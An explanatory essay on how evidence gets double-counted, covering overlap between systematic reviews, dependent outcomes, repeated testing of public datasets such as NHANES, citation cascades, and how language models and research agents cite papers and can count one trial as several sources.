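Every study in the grid has at least one tick, so the formula subtracts r from both the number of ticks and the number of cells. The result is the share of the remaining cells that have a tick. It is 0% when no two reviews share a study and 100% when all the reviews include exactly the same studies.

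Three reviews covering ten distinct studies make a grid of 30 cells. If 18 cells are ticked, ten of the ticks are first appearances and the other 8 are repeats. The corrected covered area (CCA) divides those 8 repeats by the 20 remaining cells, which gives 40%. By the usual bands, overlap is slight up to 5%, moderate from 6 to 10%, high from 11 to 15% and very high above that, so 40% is far into the top band. The bands are low because the reviews in an overview normally address somewhat different questions. Pieper and colleagues found a median CCA of 4.0% in their 60 overviews.

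The CCA describes overlap but can't say how much to discount. Suppose each of the three reviews averages six equally large studies and makes no mistakes of its own. The 18 ticks could come from eight studies that appear in two reviews each and two that appear once. They could also come from four studies that appear in all three reviews and six that appear once. The CCA is 40% in both cases, but the average correlation between two reviews' errors is 0.44 in the first and 0.67 in the second. By the formula for the effective number of reports, averaging the three reviews is worth 1.6 independent reviews in the first case and 1.3 in the second. (Going back to the ten studies and pooling those is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, either way.)

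One large review can also hide heavy overlap among the others. Pieper and colleagues imagine three reviews that contain the same five studies, and a fourth with 50 different ones. The CCA is only 6.1%, which counts as moderate overlap, although three of the four reviews rest on the same evidence. For this reason, Bracchiglione and colleagues recommend also calculating the CCA for each pair of reviews.

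The corrected covered area (CCA) gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 5,000. *Weighted corrected covered area (wCCA)* (Ying, Bougioukas and colleagues, 2025) replaces each tick with the square root of the study's sample size, which roughly tracks the study's influence on a meta-analysis. In one example, a review of zinc supplements and a review of iron supplements both include the same malaria trial, which had 836 participants. The CCA is 5.3% and the wCCA is 6.6%. If that trial had 2,836 participants, the wCCA would be 11.5% and the CCA would still be 5.3%.

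In another example, two reviews of garlic and related vegetables share three studies, but one review uses the patients with oesophageal cancer and the other uses those with stomach cancer. Only the healthy comparison group appears in both. The CCA is 12%, but it falls to 3.8% when only the shared people are counted.

How the analyst draws the grid matters even more. A review from 2015 couldn't have included a trial from 2020, so some analysts remove that cell, while others keep it and count the trial as one the review left out. Bracchiglione and colleagues built the grid in 16 ways for each of seven overviews. Within an overview, the CCA varied by 1.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The largest change was from 5.2% to 18.7%, nearly the whole range of the bands. They call the bands arbitrary and note that nobody has tested how much bias a given CCA produces. Analysts must also decide whether a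 row is a paper or a study. If one review of erenumab cites the 2017 paper on the STRIVE trial and another cites the 2021 paper, a grid with one row per paper gives an overlap of 0%.

Overlap between reviews can be useful. Bracchiglione and colleagues accept that if two teams review the same trials by different methods and agree, their agreement is evidence that neither team made a serious mistake in its review. However, it adds no evidence that the trials were sound.

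### Several results from the same patients

A trial of an antidepressant may measure depression with two questionnaires and report an effect on each. Both results belong in a meta-analysis, but they come from the same patients. If the treated group happened to be less ill from the start, both results will be too favourable.

Suppose each estimate has variance v and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their average is

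(v + v + 2 × 0.8 × v) / 4 = 0.9v.

If the errors were unrelated, as they would be with a second trial, the variance would be 0.5v. The second questionnaire reduces it by only 10%, to 0.9v. An analyst who ignores the correlation will calculate a standard error (the square root of the variance) that is √(0.5/0.9), or about 75%, of the correct size. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time will then contain it about 86% of the time.

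The analyst could keep one result and drop the other, which wastes a little information, or put the correlation into the model, which requires knowing it. Papers rarely report it. In 2010 Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson published a method, *robust variance estimation*, that doesn't need the true correlation. It works like this:

1. Group the estimates by study.
2. Give each study a total weight according to its precision, and divide that weight equally among its estimates, so that a trial gains no influence by reporting more outcomes.
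3. Take the weighted average of all the estimates.
4. Multiply each estimate's distance from that average by its weight, keeping the plus or minus sign, and add up the results within each study.
5. Square each study's total, add the squares together, and divide by the square of the sum of all the weights. This is the variance of the average.

The fourth step deals with the dependence by adding up the distances of estimates from the same study before squaring the total. Errors in the same direction therefore count for more, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

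In a simplified example, four equally weighted studies each use two questionnaires and find the same effect on both. The effects are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average is 0.3. If the eight results are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.056. The same method with results grouped by study gives 0.079, exactly what one result per study would give. Grouping therefore corrects for the redundant second questionnaire using only the data.

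Robust variance estimation assumes that errors in different studies are unrelated. It estimates the variance from how the studies' totals scatter, so it needs a fair number of studies. With few studies, analysts have to add a small-sample correction. The weights in the second step don't have to be right. Poor weights make the average less precise, but with enough studies the standard error will still reflect the lost precision.

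A *multilevel model* describes where the differences between results come from. In its common three-level form, each result is a sum of four parts:

result = overall average + study's deviation + outcome's deviation within the study + sampling error.

The analyst supplies the variance of the sampling error, which follows from the size of each study. Software then estimates how much studies differ from each other and how much outcomes differ within a study, usually by finding the values that make the observed results most likely. Those variances determine how much weight each result gets in the overall average and how uncertain that average is. Two results from one study share the study's deviation, so the model treats them as correlated and counts the second for less. The model also shows whether results vary mainly between studies or within them, which robust variance estimation alone doesn't.

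This approach requires more assumptions. The deviations should follow a normal distribution, and the standard version treats sampling errors within a study as uncorrelated, which is false when the same patients filled in both questionnaires. Analysts can guess the correlation, try several values, and then calculate robust standard errors in case the guess is wrong.

Both methods require the analyst to specify which results come from the same study. If someone enters the five papers from one ondansetron trial as five studies, both methods will treat them as independent. Neither method works when all the results come from a single dataset. Robust variance estimation then has only one group, whose weighted distances from its own average add up to zero, so the formula gives a variance of zero.

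### Many tests of one public dataset

More and more researchers are in that position, because they work on data that anyone can download. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a dataset that has three variables. A researcher tests the first variable against the second and gets a p-value of 0.001, then tests it against the third and gets 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship, and researchers usually accept a finding below 0.05.) The researcher halves the threshold to 0.025 because they ran two tests, so only the first result counts as a finding.

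Now suppose the researcher runs only the first test and puts the data online, and a stranger runs the second. Each runs one test at a significance threshold of 0.05. The same two tests of the same data have now produced two findings.

Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 sequential tests on unrelated variables. Without correction, nearly all of the 1,000 simulated datasets produced at least one false finding. For independent tests, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the expected number of false findings is five.

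They compared three ways of tightening the threshold as tests accumulate. The first divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, so the tenth test has to reach 0.005, but the risk of a false finding still grows, only more slowly. The second starts with a 5% risk budget and uses half of what remains on each test. This keeps the overall risk below 5% but leaves a threshold of about 0.00005 for the tenth test. The third also uses a budget, but adds to it whenever a test succeeds. With all three, a real effect is easier to detect if it happens to be tested early.

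All three also require a record of every test run, including unpublished ones. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a field can't fully achieve open access, an incentive to share data and a stable rate of false findings at the same time. A researcher with a good prior reason to test one relationship might object that other people's tests don't make that relationship any less likely to be real. Thompson and colleagues allow for this by suggesting, as a rule of thumb, that researchers correct for earlier tests only if they would have done so when running all the tests together. They ask researchers who skip the correction to explain why.

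### The surge of formulaic papers

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and takes laboratory samples from around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and the data are free to download. A recent cycle had more than 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if no variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the 0.05 significance threshold. A *paper mill* is a business that produces papers and sells places on the author list. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* warns that such a business could test one pair after another without any hypothesis.

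Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, collected 341 NHANES papers that each linked one predictor to one health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a statistically significant association. After Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests, 13 of the associations remained significant. That correction may be lenient, since it leaves out any unpublished tests that found no association.

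Many of the papers used only some of the available years. Four of the 14 papers on one index of inflammation used all the available NHANES data. Two of the others linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although data on both the index and diabetes were available from 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results is an easy way to get a p-value below 0.05, but Suchak and colleagues couldn't tell who had done so.

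Other papers study the same question as one another. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same predictor and outcome as at least one other paper, covering 156 predictor-outcome pairs. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled.

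Papers classed as "redundant" can still add information. Maupin and colleagues put two papers in the same set even if they covered different survey years, or if one covered men and the other women. NHANES recruits new participants for every cycle, so such papers can have few people in common, or none. The two diabetes papers overlap only in 2017 and 2018, so a reader who treated them as copies would discard real information, but they still share too much data to count as two independent studies.

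The surge extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) forecast the number of papers on 36 health datasets from the trend up to 2022. For nine of the datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast range and the papers showed signs of formulaic production. The nine included NHANES, UK Biobank (which holds health data on about half a million British volunteers) and the US database of reported drug side effects. Researchers published 23,005 papers on these nine datasets in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. Among papers on CDC WONDER, a US database that covers causes of death, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

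The case is weaker for UK Biobank than for the others. No word's frequency in the titles of its papers rose by more than about four percentage points. UK Biobank also released new data during the period, which would attract honest researchers as well. Papers in excess of the forecast are also not necessarily bad.

The main evidence that AI caused the surge is timing, as the growth began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Maupin and colleagues also showed that AI can rewrite a published paper well enough to pass a plagiarism check. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite published NHANES papers, altered the numbers to suit a slightly different group of participants, and ran the three results through a leading plagiarism checker. No single source accounted for more than 5% of the text in any of them, so none would have triggered the usual warning. Each paper took about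 two hours to produce. The test covered only three papers on well-studied topics, so it can't establish how often such rewriting succeeds, and it didn't include editors or peer reviewers.

None of this shows that any particular published paper used AI. Ready-made software for analysing NHANES existed before ChatGPT, and many researchers have to publish to keep their jobs. The datasets also became popular at different times: NHANES in 2023, the side-effects database in 2024 and CDC WONDER mainly in 2025. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered them one by one. They acknowledge they can't distinguish organised paper mills from individuals working separately with language models. AI very likely made these papers easier to write, but no one has measured how many of them would exist without it.

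Restricting access may help less than it seems. *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* argues that an application process, like UK Biobank's, encourages more thoughtful studies. But UK Biobank was among the nine, perhaps because researchers can get summaries of its genetic data without applying. TriNetX, a collection of hospital records open only to licensed institutions, was also among them, and papers using it increased eightfold in three years. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, tells reviewers to watch for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and a lack of preregistration or correction for multiple tests. Reviewers can use these signs to spot a weak paper, but they still have to check separately whether two papers use data from the same people.

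### Different questions, shared errors

Most papers on a public dataset address different questions, so they don't look like duplicates. Four of the 28 depression papers cover vitamin C intake, plant pigments in the diet, a Mediterranean diet and a score for how much a diet promotes inflammation. A literature agent could easily present them as four findings that suggest diet affects depression.

But NHANES measures diet largely by asking people to recall what they ate, and depression with one questionnaire. If depressed people tend to forget meals, or eat less of everything, all four papers will be wrong in the same direction. Adding participants won't help, even in the next cycle, because they answer the same questions. A survey can also miss certain people altogether. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British population, which affects any paper that uses its data.

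Papers based on the same sample can also share its chance errors. Suppose two diet scores correlate at 0.6 and neither has any connection with depression. Within one sample, the chance errors in their associations with depression will also correlate at about 0.6. If one association is falsely significant, the other will be too, in the same direction, about 25% of the time. If the second score came from a separate survey, the figure would be 2.5%.

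Cochrane's rule doesn't easily catch this, because the papers report different results and there is no duplicate to merge. The papers often have no registration numbers to compare either, because NHANES doesn't require researchers to register their analyses. But the title or abstract usually names the dataset, so a reader can at least group the papers by dataset.

Papers that use the same dataset can differ greatly in value. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D in the blood to depression. A fourth, by Diaz-Amaya and colleagues, used the same survey but adjusted for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food, and the association disappeared. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the fourth had two. An agent that counted papers would report three to one in favour of the link. An agent that kept one paper per dataset,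 chosen at random, would have a three in four chance of dropping the only analysis that tested another explanation.

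## How citation turns one claim into many

A claim can spread through the scientific literature without anyone collecting new data. One paper cites a study for it, a second cites the first paper, and years later a reader finds dozens of papers that make the claim, each with a reference. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened to a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that gradually weakens muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this as likely or established fact.

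### Greenberg's citation network

Greenberg built a network of everything PubMed, the main index of medical papers, contained on the claim in English up to October 2007:

1. He searched for papers that might mention β amyloid or two related molecules together with muscle disease, and found 766.
2. He read these for statements about whether the molecules are abnormally present in the patients' muscle. There were 242 papers that discussed this.
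3. He recorded which papers each statement cited. This gave 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.
4. He separated papers with experimental data on the claim from reviews, from experiments on animals or cell cultures, and from everything else.
5. He counted *citation paths*, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. There were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones.

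The number of citation paths to a claim is a poor measure of the evidence for it. Suppose ten papers appear one after another, only the first has data, and each later paper cites all the earlier ones. They contain 45 citations, which form 511 paths back to the first paper. An eleventh such paper would raise the number of paths to 1,023 but add no data.

Greenberg then ranked the papers with an algorithm like the ones search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The top ten all supported the claim, but only four had data on patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

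He identified three distortions that had given the claim its authority. The first is *citation bias*, the neglect of papers with contrary data. Six papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Four data papers supported the claim, and they received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten. Two of the contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so hostility to rival laboratories can't fully explain the imbalance. That laboratory's researchers never cited one of those two papers again, though they cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

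*Amplification* is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. One review article lay on 63% of all citation paths, compared with about 2% for a randomly chosen paper, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. An omission in those reviews could therefore mislead most later authors, and no review mentioned the contrary data.

Greenberg's third distortion, *invention*, covers several ways in which citation creates a fact that no study established. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come before other damage. Across the network, 27 papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that didn't address timing. In another case, researchers found no β amyloid or related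 protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this result as confirmation. Ten years later, 7,848 supportive paths ran through those three citations.

Greenberg also simulated a network without citation bias, in which authors accompanied every supportive statement with citations to comparable contrary data available at the time. In that network, five of the six contrary papers also ranked as authorities. The supportive papers' dominance therefore depended on what authors chose to cite. This doesn't show that the claim was false, which Greenberg did not test experimentally. A study of one claim also can't establish how common such networks are.

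### Information cascades

An unfounded consensus can form even if every author is honest and reasons well. One way this happens is through what economists call an *information cascade*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with people who decide in turn, seeing what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose several authors decide whether to endorse a claim that initially has a 50% chance of being true. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time.

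1. Ann's evidence is favourable, so she endorses the claim.
2. Bob's evidence is also favourable, so he endorses it too. Had his evidence been unfavourable, it would have cancelled Ann's, and the model assumes that he would then have followed his own and rejected the claim. Others can therefore infer that both had favourable evidence, which makes the claim 84.5% likely.
3. Carol's evidence is unfavourable. She weighs it against the two favourable pieces, concludes that the claim is 70% likely, and endorses it.
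4. Dan knows that Carol would have endorsed the claim whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and endorses the claim, as does everyone after him.

A reader who sees a hundred endorsements should be only 84.5% confident in the claim. From Carol onwards, the endorsements add no more information than those of the guru's followers, even though every author had evidence and used it sensibly. If the first two authors disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the third. In the long run, the group settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time. If all hundred authors had published their evidence, the majority would almost never point to the wrong answer.

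Cascades also start early. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, fewer than four people on average act on their own evidence before a cascade begins. But a cascade is fragile because it rests on so few people's evidence. One published piece of contrary evidence, as strong as Ann's, would lower confidence in the claim to 70%. The next author with unfavourable private evidence would then be only 50% confident in the claim and would follow their own evidence.

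Greenberg suggests that the β amyloid belief may have been a cascade. It does not fit the cascade model exactly, because the contrary evidence was in print, whereas in the model it stays private. In practice, that evidence may have been nearly as hidden, since an author who relied on the reviews would never have come across it. The model also leaves out some reasons authors had to join the consensus. Negative results are harder to publish, and grant reviewers expect a strong hypothesis that builds on the current literature. These incentives may explain why the belief lasted, even though cascades are fragile in the model.

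Misprints give a rough idea of how often authors copy references from each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined a physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were different, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people rarely make the same mistake by chance, so most of the 196 authors must have copied the reference. From this, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that only about 20% of citing authors had consulted the original or another trusted source. The estimate is shaky because it comes from one famous paper and assumes that people who copy a reference rarely read the paper. Authors can copy content in the same way. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes seven papers that quoted a passage an earlier work had distorted, six of which repeated all the distortions.

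### A letter about opioids

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, which *The Risk of Opioid Addiction* reprints. Porter and Jick had checked the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic.

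In 2017 a team led by David Juurlink of the University of Toronto found 608 citations of the letter, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. About 440 of them (72%) used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% of the 608 left out that the patients were in hospital. Some authors went much further, including one who wrote that pain patients without a history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction", as CBS News reported.

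The citations added no evidence to the letter, which gave little evidence about long-term treatment at home. Juurlink also told CBS News that hospital databases were so limited in 1980 that the files may have missed cases, including any discovered after patients went home. The figure of one in 3,000 may therefore be too low even for hospital patients.

The pain specialist Mark Sullivan told BuzzFeed News that the error lasted because the journal was prestigious and the letter was hard to find before journals went online. Juurlink's team believes the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. That is plausible, but the citation count measured what authors wrote, not how it affected prescribing.

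### Which papers language models cite

Language models tend to cite famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the fields tested. But human authors also cite famous papers far more often than typical ones, so the comparison exaggerates how much the models differ from them.

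Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made a fairer comparison. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed each sentence that contained a citation. Given the neighbouring sentences, the section heading and the paper's title, six models each wrote a replacement that cited the same number of papers as the original. The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was largest in sentences that supported a claim. In sentences that criticised or contrasted with earlier work, two of the models chose less-cited papers than people did.

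The models also wrote fewer critical citations. Another model judged that 19% of the human sentences contrasted with the cited work, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. When the human sentence contrasted with the cited work, the model's replacement supported it in 12.5% to 31% of cases. The reverse happened in 4% to 8% of cases. Giving one model, GPT-5.1, live web search made almost no difference.

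Part of this may come from the test. The surrounding text alone often doesn't show that the author was about to criticise someone, so a model given only that text will often produce a more common kind of sentence. The study also covers one field, several of its models were already old, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure what authors publish after using a model. But if authors accept such sentences, contrary findings will receive fewer mentions, which will add to the citation bias that Greenberg found.

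Models concentrate their citations even without information about which papers are famous. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models real titles and abstracts with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts. Each prompt offered 30 papers, drawn at random from a pool of 120, and allowed at most ten citations. The most-cited tenth of the pool received 23% to 30% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. The models came from three companies but largely concentrated their citations on the same papers. Literature reviews by two different models may therefore rest on much the same studies, even if every reference is real and relevant.

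### Invented references and AI-written papers

A model can also produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references by checking the titles of 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers, against large databases. Some real references also fail to match, so they used the failure rate before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections of papers, and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers mainly social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

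Subtracting a baseline matters because automatic checks produce many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-checked references in AI survey papers after software had failed to verify 939 of 5,514 citations. Most of the failures came from errors in reading the text, and only 5.1% of the 939 citations appeared to be invented. Manual checks show the same rise on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

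Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and found that 85% of the invented references survived. They also found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Later authors may have copied these titles, or several authors may have received the same invented title from a model. In either case the appearances are not independent, but someone who searches for the title will find what looks like confirmation that the paper exists.

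Copying certainly happens with other errors. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostCite* that 16 papers cited a real machine learning paper under the same wrong title. They traced the error to the citation button on a conference website, so AI need not have been involved. Of the 94 researchers they surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them.

An invented reference is an extreme case of amplification because there is no underlying source. A literature agent can't open the paper, but it can read the sentence that cites it and report the claim as supported. An AI-written review can mislead the agent more easily. If a model summarises a trial, an author publishes the summary in a review, and the agent later retrieves both the review and the trial paper, it has two papers reporting the same trial. News outlets copying one another have a similar effect, but a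 journal reference makes the copy look like separate research.

Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a similar process in which eight models wrote short reviews and opinion papers, which joined the pool of papers available for the next round. After eleven additions, the 120 original papers made up one-twelfth of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations. The models still cited each original more often than they would have by chance, but about 84% of their citations went to AI-written papers with no new data. The simulation added these papers at a fixed and very high rate, so we can't use it to predict how far real literature will change.

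Zhao and colleagues also fear that future models will learn invented references from the papers used to train them. This concern is reasonable because developers train models on open-access papers, but the study measured only the references, not their effect on later models.

### When citation tracks quality

Authors often cite a paper because it is good. Greenberg accepts that many widely repeated claims rest on sound data, and that researchers reasonably trust their colleagues' judgment. A review's author may have rejected ten weak studies before citing a strong one. Such a citation is evidence that the study is sound, as is an endorsement from a reviewer who knows which research groups are careful.

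Citations are informative to the extent that authors cite sound papers more often than unsound ones for reasons other than fame. Experts could test this by rating the methods of every paper with data on a claim, without seeing the results or citation counts, and then checking whether the higher-rated papers received more citations. Greenberg judged that the four leading β amyloid papers had serious weaknesses. They lacked counts of affected fibres, and their tests couldn't reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. But he knew which papers were famous when he assessed them.

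Greenberg found no paper that criticised or refuted the six contrary papers, so poor quality probably doesn't explain why authors neglected them. For claims that other teams have since retested, researchers can check whether the much-cited ones held up more often than less-cited ones of the same age and type, and whether citations fell or became critical after a failed replication. If a claim is cited as often and as favourably after a failed replication as before, its authority probably owes little to the evidence.

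Testing whether language models favour good papers requires a similar comparison. Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts some of the same choices as the models, and the experts' combined selections were no more concentrated on particular papers than random picks would be. This is weak evidence that competent readers wouldn't all pick the models' favourites, because one person completed 41 of the 53 expert tasks. The models may also have recognised famous papers by their titles. Blind ratings of the papers' methods would be a better test.

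Anyone who opened the opioid letter could see, without a study of this kind, that it was poor evidence about people taking opioids at home for years. Its first sentence describes the patients as hospitalized.

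## How research agents multiply a single source

A literature agent can present one source as several within a single answer, even if every page it cites is real and supports the claim. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, measured how often this happens in Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. They took 256 answers that had passed the service's own correctness check and traced each citation to its *evidence root*, their term for an underlying source. In 85 answers (33%), several cited web pages led back to one root. Another 27 answers had no valid citation or only one supporting source. Of the remaining 229 answers, which all appeared to have several sources, 37% had only one.

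The audit covers one service and leaves out incorrect answers, so it can't show whether answers with a single root are wrong more often.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether erenumab prevents migraine, and the evidence is again the three papers, two from the STRIVE trial (2017 and 2021) and one from ARISE (2018).

### Search and ranking

Booth points out in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification* that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely on Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers. He asks what searching all three adds to independent retrieval. UBC Wiki's *Semantic Scholar* lists two more tools that use the same index, SciSpace and Research Rabbit. If the index includes the 2017 paper, any of these tools can find it. A careful user might feel reassured when three of them return the paper, but would learn nothing more about the drug than from finding it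 once.

The tools' collections don't overlap completely. Consensus also searches the OpenAlex index and runs its own crawl of the scholarly web, according to Bentley University's *what is consensus ai*. Another tool, scite, built its collection through agreements with publishers. Two tools with the same index can also rank papers differently, so a second search may turn up a trial that the first tool ranked too low to show. Searching with a second tool is therefore a reasonable way to look for more papers, although a paper missing from the shared index may be missing from every list.

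Indexes can also create duplicates because they combine records from several places. Booth warns that a tool may not recognise that two records describe the same paper, and may cite them as separate references. An agent that retrieves the 2017 paper twice and the 2021 paper once has three STRIVE references before it reads either paper. Removing duplicates by title and DOI would still leave at least two.

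Next, the agent ranks what it found. Some systems run several agents on one question and merge their lists with a formula that favours items found more than once. One example is CARA, which answers questions from a database of linked entities. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARA*, describe it, three agents search the database in parallel, and each item u gets the score

score(u) = 1/rank₁(u) + 1/rank₂(u) + 1/rank₃(u),

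where rank₁(u) is the item's place in the first agent's list, and so on. An agent that didn't find the item adds nothing. Suppose CARA's formula merged these three lists of erenumab papers:

| Paper | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, 2017 | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| STRIVE, 2021 | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.33 |
| ARISE, 2018 | Not found | Not found | 1st | 1 |

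If the system keeps only the top two papers, it keeps two from STRIVE and drops the only other trial, even though one agent ranked that trial first. The original 2009 formula, which CARA adapts, gives agreement even more weight. It adds a constant, usually 60, to each rank before dividing 1 by the result. A paper that two agents rank 60th then scores 2/120, more than the 1/61 for a paper that only one agent found and ranked first.

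Liu and colleagues want the formula to reward consensus between agents, which makes sense for finding relevant items, because an item that turns up on several search paths is probably on topic. But CARA's three agents run the same language model over the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence of relevance than agreement between different systems would be, and it is no evidence that a retrieved paper's finding is true. This becomes a problem when a later stage treats a high score as strong support for the finding, or when a short list has no room for the second trial.

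A single tool can also favour one trial. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025) describes how Consensus starts with about 1,500 results, reranks them by relevance, citation counts, recency and journal reputation, and keeps 20 in its Pro mode. A famous trial would rank well on these criteria, and so would the much-cited reviews that summarise it.

### Summaries that keep the paper and lose the trial

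Agents often write their answers from notes instead of the papers. In the system examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the writing component receives a plan, a one-page note from each of several research agents, and a list of the web addresses those agents verified. Each note numbers its references separately. If one research agent reads the 2017 erenumab paper and another reads the 2021 paper, the writing component receives two notes reporting that the drug worked, under different reference numbers. It can recognize that they describe the same trial if both mention STRIVE, but a one-page note about a drug's effects can easily leave out the trial's name.

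A more detailed record doesn't necessarily solve this. ProClaim, an open-source agent for checking scientific claims, stores each fact it extracts with its source paper and labels the fact as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a record improved the agent's verdicts compared with letting papers pile up in the model's context. But the two STRIVE papers would still appear as two supporting papers unless an extracted fact happened to name the trial.

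Some of the correct answers in the ProClaim test also depend on counting papers. For claims that one protein regulates a gene, the correct answer is "support" if at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect. Experts had read the relevant sentences, so these labels are probably much better than a raw count. Still, an agent that counted five papers from one dataset as five independent findings could get full marks.

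### The Consensus Meter

When the agent combines its notes, it may count papers. For yes-or-no questions, Consensus displays a bar called the Consensus Meter, which shows how many papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1* (2026) still described it in July 2026. In an SMU Libraries example asking whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the meter shows seven papers for "yes", two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no". If three of the seven "yes" papers came from one trial, a count of trials would be five "yes" to four "no" instead of seven to four.

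McGill University's Office for Science and Society tested Consensus in September 2025 and described the results in *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* The meter suggested that most evidence favoured ivermectin as a cancer treatment, while the text beside it said there wasn't enough evidence in humans. The meter was similarly misleading for several other questions, including whether fentanyl is quickly absorbed through the skin. According to the article, the meter relies on few papers and doesn't seem to take their quality into account. In Quick mode, Consensus summarises at most ten papers, using only their abstracts. According to SMU Libraries, users can open the details to see how recent and how highly cited the "yes" papers are, and how many are randomised trials. These details partly address the concern about quality, but they don't show whether two papers share a trial.

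Booth describes the meter as vote-counting and adds that some of the studies in his example were systematic reviews. If Consensus found the three erenumab papers and a review that pooled STRIVE and ARISE, the meter could show four votes for "yes" from two trials. Neither Booth nor McGill OSS checked how many of the papers they saw shared a source, so we don't know how much this double counting distorts a typical result.

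An agent's instructions can also define corroboration as a count of pages. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions that let an agent call a figure "corroborated" if more than one page it retrieved shows the figure. The agent must name each page and say so if only one has the figure. This rule stops an agent from claiming support from pages it never read, but two news stories based on the same press release would satisfy it.

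### An agent's own notes

Some agents keep a long-term memory that makes work from one session available in the next. An agent that saves a summary of the 2017 erenumab paper may retrieve that summary a month later alongside the paper. If it then saves a new summary based on both, it has three records that all come from one trial.

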